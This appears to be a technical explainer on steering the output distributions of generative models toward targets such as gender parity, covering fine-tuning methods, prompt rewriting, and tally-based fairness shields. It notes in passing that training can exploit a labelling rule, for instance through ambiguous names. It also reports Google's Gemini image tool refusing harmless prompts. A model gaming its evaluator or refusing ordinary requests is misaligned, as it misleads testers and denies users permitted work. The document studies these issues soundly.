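Each character scores −1 if male, 0 if undetermined and 1 if female, and the average for the lawyers in Gemma's stories starts at −0.64. Reducing the squared gap between this average and 0 amounts to giving each story a reward of −2 times the current average times its own score. Stories about women therefore start with a reward of 1.28 and stories about men with −1.28. Both rewards move toward 0 as the shares approach parity, and they change sign if women become the majority. Unlike a fixed reward, the reward for a story depends on what else the model is producing.

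The best model under this loss is also an exponential tilt, but it falls short of the target because the KL term keeps it closer to the original model. In the lawyer example, the best model would produce 37% women with $\lambda$ at 1, 48% at 0.1 and 49.8% at 0.01. When $\lambda$ is very small, the target term dominates the loss, and the trained model can drift further from the original than it needs to.

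A batch of samples overstates the squared gap, because chance moves the batch average away from the true one. If a perfectly balanced model writes 64 stories, the squared gap averages 1/64, the same as the true squared gap for a model with a 56–44 split. Training on the uncorrected figure would also encourage the model to hide the lawyer's gender, since undetermined stories all score 0 and don't vary. Smith and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the chance contribution from a batch of $M$ outputs,

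$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(h(x_m)-\bar h\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the batch average. The corrected penalty is right on average at any batch size above one.

CGM-reward instead estimates the weight $\alpha$ in advance from samples of the original model, as Khalifa and colleagues do. It then trains with a reward of $\alpha h(x)$ and a KL penalty, so it can use existing reinforcement learning software. The two methods differ in that CGM-reward minimises the KL divergence from the trained model to the tilt, while Khalifa and colleagues minimise the divergence from the tilt to the trained model.

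### Results on stories, animals and proteins

Smith and colleagues trained Gemma on eight professions at once, with 64 stories per profession in each of 200 steps, or about 102,000 stories in all. They trained only added weights, equal to about 1% of the model's size. CGM-relax reduced the average gender imbalance by up to 94%, compared with about 81% for Khalifa and colleagues' method, but it moved the model further from the original. CGM-reward did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the original model.

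The improvement carried over only partly to professions not used in training. Of six such professions, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. Training may have made women more common in general, which would improve the balance in professions the model associates with men and worsen it in those it associates with women.

The table shows the results of CGM-relax on four models. TarFlow generates images, while ESM3-open and Genie2 design proteins. Each run used one H100, a data-centre chip.

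| Model | Target averages | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (stories) | 8 | 6 hours | Gender imbalance reduced by up to 94% |
| TarFlow (animals) | 5 | 3 hours | Distance from equal shares reduced from 0.306 to 0.101 |
| ESM3-open (proteins) | 99 | 2.3 hours | Distance from natural proteins roughly halved |
| Genie2 (proteins) | 99 | 48 hours | Distance from natural proteins reduced nearly fivefold |

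These times are for one run, but CGM-relax usually takes several because the developer has to try different values of $\lambda$. Sampling from the trained model takes no more compute than sampling from the original.

TarFlow was trained to generate six wild animals equally often. Foxes rose from 2.6% of the images to 15.7% and wolves from 4.0% to 17.5%, close to the target of 16.7%. But tigers, which were already too rare at 12.6%, fell to 8.5%. About 8% of the images showed none of the six animals, often showing a cat or a dog instead. Counting those images as errors would put the distance from equal shares at about 0.15. Image quality also worsened. Some images blended several animals, and the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. CGM-reward barely changed the animal shares.

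A developer could try to get more variety from the protein models simply by making sampling more random. For Genie2, this made 74% of the designs implausible, compared with 14% after CGM-relax. For ESM3-open, raising the temperature made 97% of its designs implausible.

### Rare events and many targets

These methods work less well the rarer the output is. Smith and colleagues simulated using them to halve the frequency of a rare kind of output, with batches of 100. Both methods removed 80% to 90% of the error when the output started at one in 100, but only about half when it started at one in 1,000, because nine out of ten batches then contained no example to learn from. Both did even worse on rarer outputs, although larger batches might help.

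Making a rare output common requires a large change to the model's distribution. Raising an output's frequency from 0.1% to 80% takes a KL divergence of about 5 nats, roughly 19 times as much as balancing the lawyers. Some training runs that started from rarer outputs never moved from the original model because they happened to draw too few examples of those outputs.

CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 targets at once, but moved the model further than necessary. CGM-reward usually failed with more than 30 targets. It has to weight samples from the original model so that they match every target at once, and with many targets there are usually no such weights, even for 100,000 samples. For the protein models, Smith and colleagues had to cut the number of targets from 99 to 15 before they could use CGM-reward.

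### Rewards that depend on the group

Two methods from 2026 adapt the same idea to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and favours those whose rewards are above the group's average. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that if a developer scores the whole group on how well it matches the target, every answer gets the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing.

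*Sample What You Say* bases each answer's reward on how much the group of samples overproduces or underproduces that answer. Suppose the target is 70% heads and ten flips come out as nine heads and one tail. The tail then gets a higher reward than the heads, but in a group with five tails, each tail would get a lower one. This training brought models much closer to target distributions they had not been trained on and largely preserved their general abilities. It directly addresses the failure of models that can state a coin's probability but can't produce flips that match it.

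*MaD-RL* (2026) combines a target mix of categories with a reward for doing the task well. For example, a developer could specify a mix of programming languages for answers to coding problems while rewarding code that works.

### Balancing several groups in images

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) trains an image model with two losses. The first moves chosen attributes towards a target distribution, and the second keeps each image similar to what the original model would have generated. Jung and colleagues keep the second loss but replace the first with multi-group proportional representation, which measures the largest gap in representation across many groups and combinations of groups.

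When a model is trained to reduce its largest gap, estimating that gap takes many images, which would be slow to generate at every step. The worst-off group also changes during training, so correcting racial balance can undo a recent correction to gender balance. Jung and colleagues therefore store recent images and recent worst gaps. Each step uses both stored and new images to reduce the sum of all the stored gaps, and new entries replace the oldest ones.

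Tests of the method used prompts for seven professions, such as chefs and nurses. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and lower representation scores are better.

| Method | Gender | Gender, age and race | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Jung and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

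FairDiffusion adjusted only gender. The score in the last row is a large improvement, but it depends on the same unreliable race labels as the earlier measurements, so it is an uncertain measure of the true balance across races.

### Spectrum Tuning

The methods so far train a model towards targets chosen in advance. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead train models to match whatever distribution a prompt describes. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers, poems of a particular form and random draws from numerical distributions. Each training example is a task description followed by many outputs in random order.

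The model learns to predict the outputs but not the descriptions. It predicts the first output from the description alone, so, as in pretraining, it does best by matching its probabilities to how common each possible output is. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones. Training makes only one pass through the data, because a model that memorised particular outputs would no longer learn their frequencies.

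Sorensen and colleagues applied this to the pretrained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They asked for 100 answers to each of 22 open-ended tasks whose answers a program could check. The models tuned this way averaged 40.5 distinct valid answers for Gemma, 32.2 for Qwen and 37.4 for Llama. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions averaged at most 6.2, 10.1 and 24.0, respectively.

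The tuned models also matched distributions well on sources they had not seen. They were closer to the target than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equal in 10 and worse in one. On a set of global opinion questions, the tuned Gemma had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.077, compared with 0.094 for the pretrained model and 0.270 for the instruction-tuned one. These figures come from the probabilities of listed options. Jo's experiment with Pew questions is a reason to doubt that the gains extend to free text.

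The content of the training data mattered as well as its format. When Sorensen and colleagues trained on tasks that test knowledge and ability, using the same format, the average divergence was 0.111. It was 0.086 with an equal amount of their own data and 0.069 with the full set.

The tuned models performed about as well as the pretrained ones on standard tests, but generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones. They also often ignored instructions such as "in five words". They suit simulated surveys or synthetic data better than everyday chat.

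### Keeping variety through post-training

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to prevent post-training from removing variety in the first place. They separate what a response is about from how the model writes it. If $z$ is a short list of tags, such as a topic, a place and the people involved, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

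$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z).$$

Post-training should improve $Q$, the writing, but it usually also narrows $R$, the choice of content, to whatever the example answers happen to cover. Annotation-anchored training keeps them apart in three steps:

1. During pretraining, another model adds tags to each passage, and the new model learns to write the tags before the text.
2. During post-training, the example answers also have tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so its habits in choosing tags stay roughly as they were.
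3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes its own tags and then a response that fits them.

Springer and colleagues measured the variety of stories with an entropy score averaged over attributes such as genre and location. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, while annotation-anchored training gave 8.30, avoiding about 85% of that drop. Annotation-anchored training averaged 62.3% accuracy on nine standard tests, compared with 62.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also made variety depend much less on the example answers. When the post-training stories used fewer types of narrator persona, the variety of personas in the output hardly changed.

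The method has to start at pretraining. Adding tags only in post-training gave a one-billion-parameter model a score of 7.06, not much above the 6.64 of ordinary fine-tuning and well below the 7.67 of the full method. A developer with a finished model therefore can't use the method without repeating pretraining. It also doesn't aim for a chosen target, because it preserves the proportions in the pretraining data. If most of the lawyers in that data are men, most of the lawyers the model generates will be men too.

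MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), trains an existing model to answer each prompt in six roles, identified only by number ("You are role 1"). An answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five. To stop the model from earning the bonus with nonsense, MoDA gives it only to answers whose quality exceeds a threshold based on five answers from the original model.

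For Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning, training raised the average distance between answers to new open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482. DivPO, an earlier method that trains on pairs of rare good answers and common bad ones, reached 0.274. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original gave 18.

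The gains were uneven. On a task of generating ideas for scientific papers, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and judged quality fell slightly. With reasoning turned on, the answers to new open-ended prompts became far more varied, at 0.909, but average quality on the NoveltyBench prompts fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Training on the diversity bonus without any reward for quality produced the most varied answers but ruined the model's accuracy when it answered in a role.

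Most of the variety in MoDA comes from changing the role. A user who sends a prompt without a role gets the model's standard behaviour, so the service would have to assign roles at random to meet a minimum level of diversity across users. That minimum would then apply to the whole service, including the program that assigns the roles.

### Testing the trained model

For a single target on known prompts, such as gender parity in eight professions, CGM-relax needs the least compute of these methods for its effect. It takes a few hours on one chip, plus the search for $\lambda$. Spectrum Tuning makes more sense when the targets change from prompt to prompt, and annotation-anchored training when a developer is building a model from the start and wants general variety more than specific proportions. None of these methods guarantees the result, because training only approximates the mathematically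 optimal distribution.

The approximation can determine whether the model passes. Suppose the average reductions that Smith and colleagues report applied to Gemma's original gap of 64 points between male and female lawyers. A 94% reduction would leave 48% women, which is within the tolerance of 45% to 55%. An 81% reduction would leave 44%, which is outside it. Even at 48%, the model needs about 2,400 labelled stories to have a 90% chance of passing the equivalence test. Stories generated during training don't count, because they came from earlier versions of the model.

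The test also has to use the prompts that the requirement covers. Smith and colleagues' training prompts included the sentence asking for male and female characters with roughly equal probability. Their results may not hold when a user leaves that sentence out, just as the results for eight professions did not hold for all of the other six.

The labelling rule also needs to be checked again after training, because training favours anything that changes the label, whether or not a reader would notice. In all four stories that Smith and colleagues print from the retrained model, their rule has to infer gender from the character's first name, and two of the characters are called Sam, a name used for both men and women. Four stories are too few to show that the model learned to exploit the rule. But their measure of imbalance excludes stories in which the character's gender is undetermined, so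 it would not reveal an increase in such stories.

The tester therefore needs new hand labels, from a random sample of the retrained model's stories, to correct the final count.

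## Enforcing a target while outputs are being generated

A company can also leave the model unchanged and correct the share of female lawyers as requests come in. It can toss a coin for each request, regardless of earlier results, and add "the lawyer is a woman" or "the lawyer is a man" to the prompt. Or it can keep a tally and overrule the model when the tally becomes too lopsided. The table shows ten stories under each method, with F for a female lawyer and M for a male one.

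| Method | Ten stories in order | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | M M M M F M M M M M | 1 |
| Coin toss for each request | F M F F M F M F F M | 6 |
| Tally that keeps the totals within two of each other | M M F M F M F M F M | 4 |

The coin gives every user an even chance of a male or female lawyer, whatever earlier users received. It doesn't guarantee a balanced set, and in 17% of sets of ten stories, at most three lawyers would be women. The tally guarantees that 1,000 stories include between 499 and 501 women, but it makes each story depend on other users' stories. A user who arrives when there have been two more men than women will always get a story about a woman. Both methods work only if the model follows the added instruction.

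Choosing the lawyer's gender by coin toss for every request changes it in half of the stories. A developer who knows that the model makes the lawyer a woman in 18% of stories can instead add "the lawyer is a woman" to a random 39% of prompts. That changes the gender in 32% of the stories, the minimum needed to raise the share of women from 18% to 50%.

### Filters that shift the distribution

A filter that discards outputs one at a time can unintentionally change the proportions among those that remain. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a similar effect in training data, after the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures before training its image generator DALL·E 2. The filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. A test model trained on the unfiltered pictures drew mostly men for the prompt "a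 ceo", and one trained on the filtered pictures drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers may also have been biased. It largely fixed the problem by giving more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filters had made rarer.

A filter on outputs can have the same effect. If a generator produced equal numbers of images of women and men, and its filter blocked 14% of the images of women and 6% of the images of men, women would make up 47.8% of the images users see, even if every blocked image broke the rules.

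A filter can also correct the shares if it works at random and someone has measured the model first. If it keeps every story about a female lawyer and a random 22% of those about male lawyers (0.18/0.82), half of the remaining stories have a female lawyer. The result is exactly the exponential tilt from the previous section. The model has to write about 2.8 stories for each one that a user receives.

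### Random prompt rewriting

Changing the prompt takes less computation than discarding outputs. An early example is the change OpenAI announced in 2022 in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, so that images of people would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said that the change worked "at the system level" but didn't explain how. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This ratio doesn't show how often users said so, since the rate could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

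OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) discloses more about the method. ChatGPT rewrites a user's request before the image model receives it. In early trials the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions of people when the request gave none. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT changed the right prompts and which races and genders it added. It acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and go against what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to non-human things. A second rewriting step raised the score on OpenAI's tests from 64.0 to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without it to avoid delays and complexity.

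A language model that rewrites prompts doesn't necessarily do so at random. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) tested DALL·E 3 in the spring of 2024. ChatGPT rewrote "a group of rich people" to specify "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some variety in skin tone. For "a successful person", the rewritten prompts didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 images showed a young man who appeared to be white.

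The word "diverse" can help in a prompt for a picture of a group, because one image can show the variety. With pictures of one person, the variety has to come from differences between images. The rewriter would have to name a particular gender and ethnicity for each image, with the right frequencies across images, and language models are poor at making such random choices. A program with a random number generator can choose the attributes for the rewriter.

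### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024, users found that the image generator in Google's Gemini app drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation three weeks after the feature launched. Google had tuned the feature, which was built on Imagen 2, to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Because its users live all over the world, Google also wanted open requests, such as one for football players or someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people. It intended requests for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, to produce images that matched the request.

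Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. He didn't specify in the statement whether the tuning changed the model's weights or the prompts it received.

Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Google withdrew image generation of people on 22 February, the day before Raghavan's statement. Google promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on. According to Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and evaluations.

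A prompt that doesn't mention a person's race may still imply it. "A German soldier in 1943" largely settles race through the setting, while "someone walking a dog" leaves it open. A system that intervenes whenever a prompt names no race, as OpenAI's did in 2022, would treat the two prompts alike. A system whose target depends on the prompt has to decide whether the setting leaves the attribute open before choosing each group's share of the outputs. Those shares can also depend on the setting. Baum and Villasenor point out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo need different mixes of people, though neither prompt mentions ethnicity.

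Testing has to cover both kinds of prompt. Google's tuning would have scored well on a test that used only open prompts, because it produced variety. The error in the images of soldiers was easier to catch than a skewed share of lawyers, because a reviewer could see it in a single image.

### Counters and deadlines

Cheng and colleagues enforce their limits on the gap between appearances by rewriting prompts only when a group is about to miss its deadline. Suppose each of four ethnic groups has to appear at least once in every 50 images of business leaders. The program works as follows:

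1. Give each group a counter that starts at 50, the number of images left before its deadline.
2. When a prompt arrives, ask a language model whether it concerns business leaders and leaves ethnicity open. If not, pass it on unchanged and leave the counters alone.
3. Otherwise, look for a number $k$ such that $k$ groups each have exactly $k$ images left. If there is one, pick one of those groups at random and add an instruction to show it.
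4. Generate the image and have a vision model label it. Reset the counter of the group it shows to 50 and subtract 1 from the others.

In the paper's example, the generator keeps drawing Asian business leaders. After 47 of them, each of the other three groups must appear within the next three images, so the program has to give one image to each group. It requests a Caucasian leader, then a Latino one, then an African American one. If it waited until each group had only one image left, all three would need the same image.

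If this generator drew only Asian leaders unless prompted otherwise, 94% of the leaders would still be Asian, the most that a deadline of 50 allows. A shorter deadline would balance the images better but require overriding the generator's output more often.

The third step also needs a correction if groups have different deadlines, which Cheng and colleagues allow. Suppose three groups that never appear unprompted have deadlines of 5, 6 and 6 images. After four images they have 1, 2 and 2 left, so three groups must appear in the next two images and one will miss its deadline. The program should intervene whenever at least $k$ groups have $k$ or fewer images left, starting with the group that has the fewest left.

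Cheng and colleagues built the system as a web service with open models and also tried it with GLM-4, a Chinese commercial system. Without enforcement, GLM-4 drew almost only white people when asked for overweight people. The example images made with enforcement show a much wider range, but they don't measure how often enforcement succeeds. The team also asked GLM-4, without enforcement, for 80 images of successful people, each different from the last. They tracked four attributes, including gender and occupation, and checked how many of the possible pairings of values from any two attributes appeared. Each sequence covered less than 40% of the pairings, and most stopped gaining new ones after about 25 images.

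The deadlines hold only if the checks, the labels and the added instructions all work. If the generator doesn't follow one instruction when every remaining image is already assigned to a group, some group will miss its deadline. Adding the instructions a few images earlier would leave room for a second attempt.

### What a tracker can guarantee

A program can also track the share itself. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model a system's outputs as tosses of a coin whose bias may change. A running average is enough to report the share so far. Nobody can predict the long-run share without assumptions about the coin, because a coin that has landed tails a million times could land heads from then on. If the bias is fixed, their formula gives a 95% confidence margin of 4.3 percentage points around the observed share after 1,000 tosses. The margin is 9.4 points if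 the guarantee must hold after every toss at once.

Controlling the share of women takes weaker assumptions than predicting it. Suppose a program requires a woman in the next story whenever the share so far is at most one half, and a man otherwise. After $t$ stories, the share is within $1/t$ of one half, however the model behaves. But the program doesn't take into account what the model would have written, so it can override the model more often than necessary.

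*Fairness Shields* (2024) introduced a program that guarantees a tally of outputs will meet its target at the end of a fixed period. It uses the fewest interventions on average when the outputs behave like flips of a coin with a known, constant bias. The program works backwards from the end of the period, calculating the expected number of interventions needed to finish from each possible tally. This number is set to infinity for tallies from which the target can't be reached. The program overrules an output only when that lowers the expected total number of interventions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a wrong estimate of the bias leads to more interventions but does not break the guarantee.

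Intervening as little as possible can produce results that look strange to users. Suppose at least 45 of 100 lawyers have to be women, and every intervention counts equally. Waiting can reduce the number of interventions, since more women may turn up by chance. If the model generates women 18% of the time, about 12 of the first 67 lawyers would be women, and the program would then have to make all of the last 33 lawyers women.

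Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, spread the interventions out. When an output would worsen the imbalance, their program overrules it with a probability that grows with the imbalance. For the share of female lawyers to settle at 50%, this probability must be 39% when the share is 50%, the same as for random rewriting without memory. In the long run the program changes 32% of the stories, which equals the gap between the model's share and the target. The program can estimate an unknown bias while it runs, but if the bias keeps changing, it can only keep the share within a range.

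They compared this program with two earlier ones on standard datasets of decisions about people, such as who receives a loan. After 500 decisions, the gap in approval rates between two groups averaged 2.6 percentage points with this program, and 3.6 and 7.2 with the earlier ones. This program intervened about 25 times, and the earlier ones about 24 and 6 times. The researchers' formula for short-term deviations applies only if the tolerated range includes the model's own rate, so it would not cover a model with a rate of 18% that has to stay between 45% and 55%.

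Some programs enforce a target by checking each decision and reversing it when necessary. A loan decision is easy to reverse, but changing a lawyer's gender in a generated story usually means generating a second story. A service that rewrites the prompt in advance avoids the second generation, but its operator can't tell what the model would have written from the original prompt.

### Verbalized sampling

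The methods so far need a list of groups and a target for each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get more variety without such a list. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A program can then draw one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. In one example from the original paper, the five probabilities add up to 0.62, so the program has to rescale them before drawing.

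The explanation is that post-training on human ratings favors typical answers. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the one to which a base model gave higher probability. Training on such ratings works like lowering the temperature, so a model asked for one joke returns the most typical joke. If asked for five, it returns the most typical list, which still contains five different jokes.

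In creative writing, the method in *Verbalized Sampling* produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Scores from human judges rose by 25.7%. More capable models gained more. Users can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones with a probability below, say, 10%. Very long lists of answers lowered the quality, so the paper uses five at a time for creative tasks.

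The stated probabilities may contribute little to the variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one list. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The probabilities may still be useful as weights for drawing from the list, which coverage doesn't measure.

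In verbalized sampling, the model supplies the probabilities, so the method can't be used to meet a chosen target such as 50% women. It also doesn't guarantee variety across users. If the model gives everyone the same five jokes, the effective number of outputs can't exceed five.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

In verbalized rejection sampling, the user sets the target and the model judges proposed values. Suppose the target is a coin that lands on 1 in 70% of tosses. A program proposes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and Xiao and colleagues ask the model whether to accept it. In ordinary rejection sampling, the probability of accepting $x$ is

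$$A(x)=\frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)},\qquad M=\max_x\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the target and $Q$ the distribution of proposals. Here $M$ is 1.4, so the model should accept every 1 and 43% of the 0s. On average, 1.4 proposals yield one accepted value, and with fair-coin proposals the figure never exceeds two.

This reduced Llama-3.1-70B's error from about 20 percentage points to 6, averaged over all the probabilities and wordings tested. Roughly half of the remaining error was due to chance. The error fell by more than half in most cases, and the three other models improved too.

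The method helps even though the model still has to make a random decision. Half of the proposals should always be accepted, which models handle well, so the model's bias affects only the other half. If the model accepted 0s 20 percentage points too often, the final share of 1s would be off by 9 points, compared with 20 points for the same bias in a direct answer.

The wording of the prompt also helps, for reasons that remain unclear. When Xiao and colleagues removed the outside randomness by proposing a 1 every time, the error was about 12 points, compared with about 6 for the full method. The model often miscalculated the acceptance probability, but telling it to use the right formula raised the full method's error slightly, to about 7 points.

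### Drawing the random number outside the model

A program can simply draw from the target and pass the result to the model.

| Method | Source of the target | Source of the randomness | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | Probabilities the model states | A program that draws from the list | Several answers for each one used |
| Verbalized rejection sampling | The user | A program's proposals and the model's decisions | Up to two proposals per value, on average |
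| External draw | The user or developer | A program | One random number |

For a coin with a known probability, the external draw is better because it has no bias and the model doesn't have to decide anything. Xiao and colleagues agree that a program is preferable where one is available, and present their method for settings where a model can't use tools. But their experiments used a program to make the proposals, and a program that can propose a fair coin toss could toss the 70% coin itself. A person could instead propose 0 and 1 alternately, without random numbers, but would still have to run the procedure.

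The model's judgement is more useful when nobody can write down the target, such as the range of replies a shy person might give. Verbalized sampling can supply the options and rough weights, and a random number generator can choose among them. *Forty Shades of Blue* mentions another approach, String Seed of Thought, which gives the model random strings as a source of randomness.

When an external draw sets one attribute of a story, such as a lawyer's gender, the instruction that gives the model the result can also change the story in other ways, for example by making the lawyer's gender part of the plot. Discarding stories at random avoids this because it leaves the mix of stories within each gender unchanged, but it takes more computation.

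### Altered requests and stored records

All of these methods can change one person's output for the sake of a total that the person never sees. A user who pictured a male lawyer but didn't mention it may get a woman. A developer can reply that the model has to give the lawyer some gender, and that the user didn't choose an 82% chance of a man either. This defence is strongest for a random draw without memory, which gives every user the same odds. It is weaker for a tally, where strangers' requests affect the result, and it fails when the request already determines the attribute, as with the soldiers. Showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them change it would answer much of the objection, though the totals would then depend partly on their choices.

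A tracker also has to keep records, but these can be small. Tracking four groups in each of 100 professions takes 400 counters and no names or prompts. Balancing the stories that each user receives would require a separate history for every user, which is much more sensitive. Users can manipulate shared counters too. With the tally from the start of this section, someone could request stories about lawyers until men were two ahead, which would guarantee that the next user to request one got a woman.

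The tracker has to label every output too, so labelling mistakes distort the balance. If it uses the earlier classifier, which recognises 99% of women and 95% of men, an even tally means that 47.9% of the lawyers are actually women.

A shuffled deck avoids most of these problems. The program shuffles 50 cards marked "woman" and 50 marked "man", draws one for each request, and reshuffles the full deck after 100 requests. Exactly 50 prompts in each block of 100 then specify a woman, and the program stores only the remaining cards. Clinical trials use the same method to keep treatment groups equal in size. The deck controls only the instructions, so someone still has to label a sample of the stories to find out how often the model followed them.
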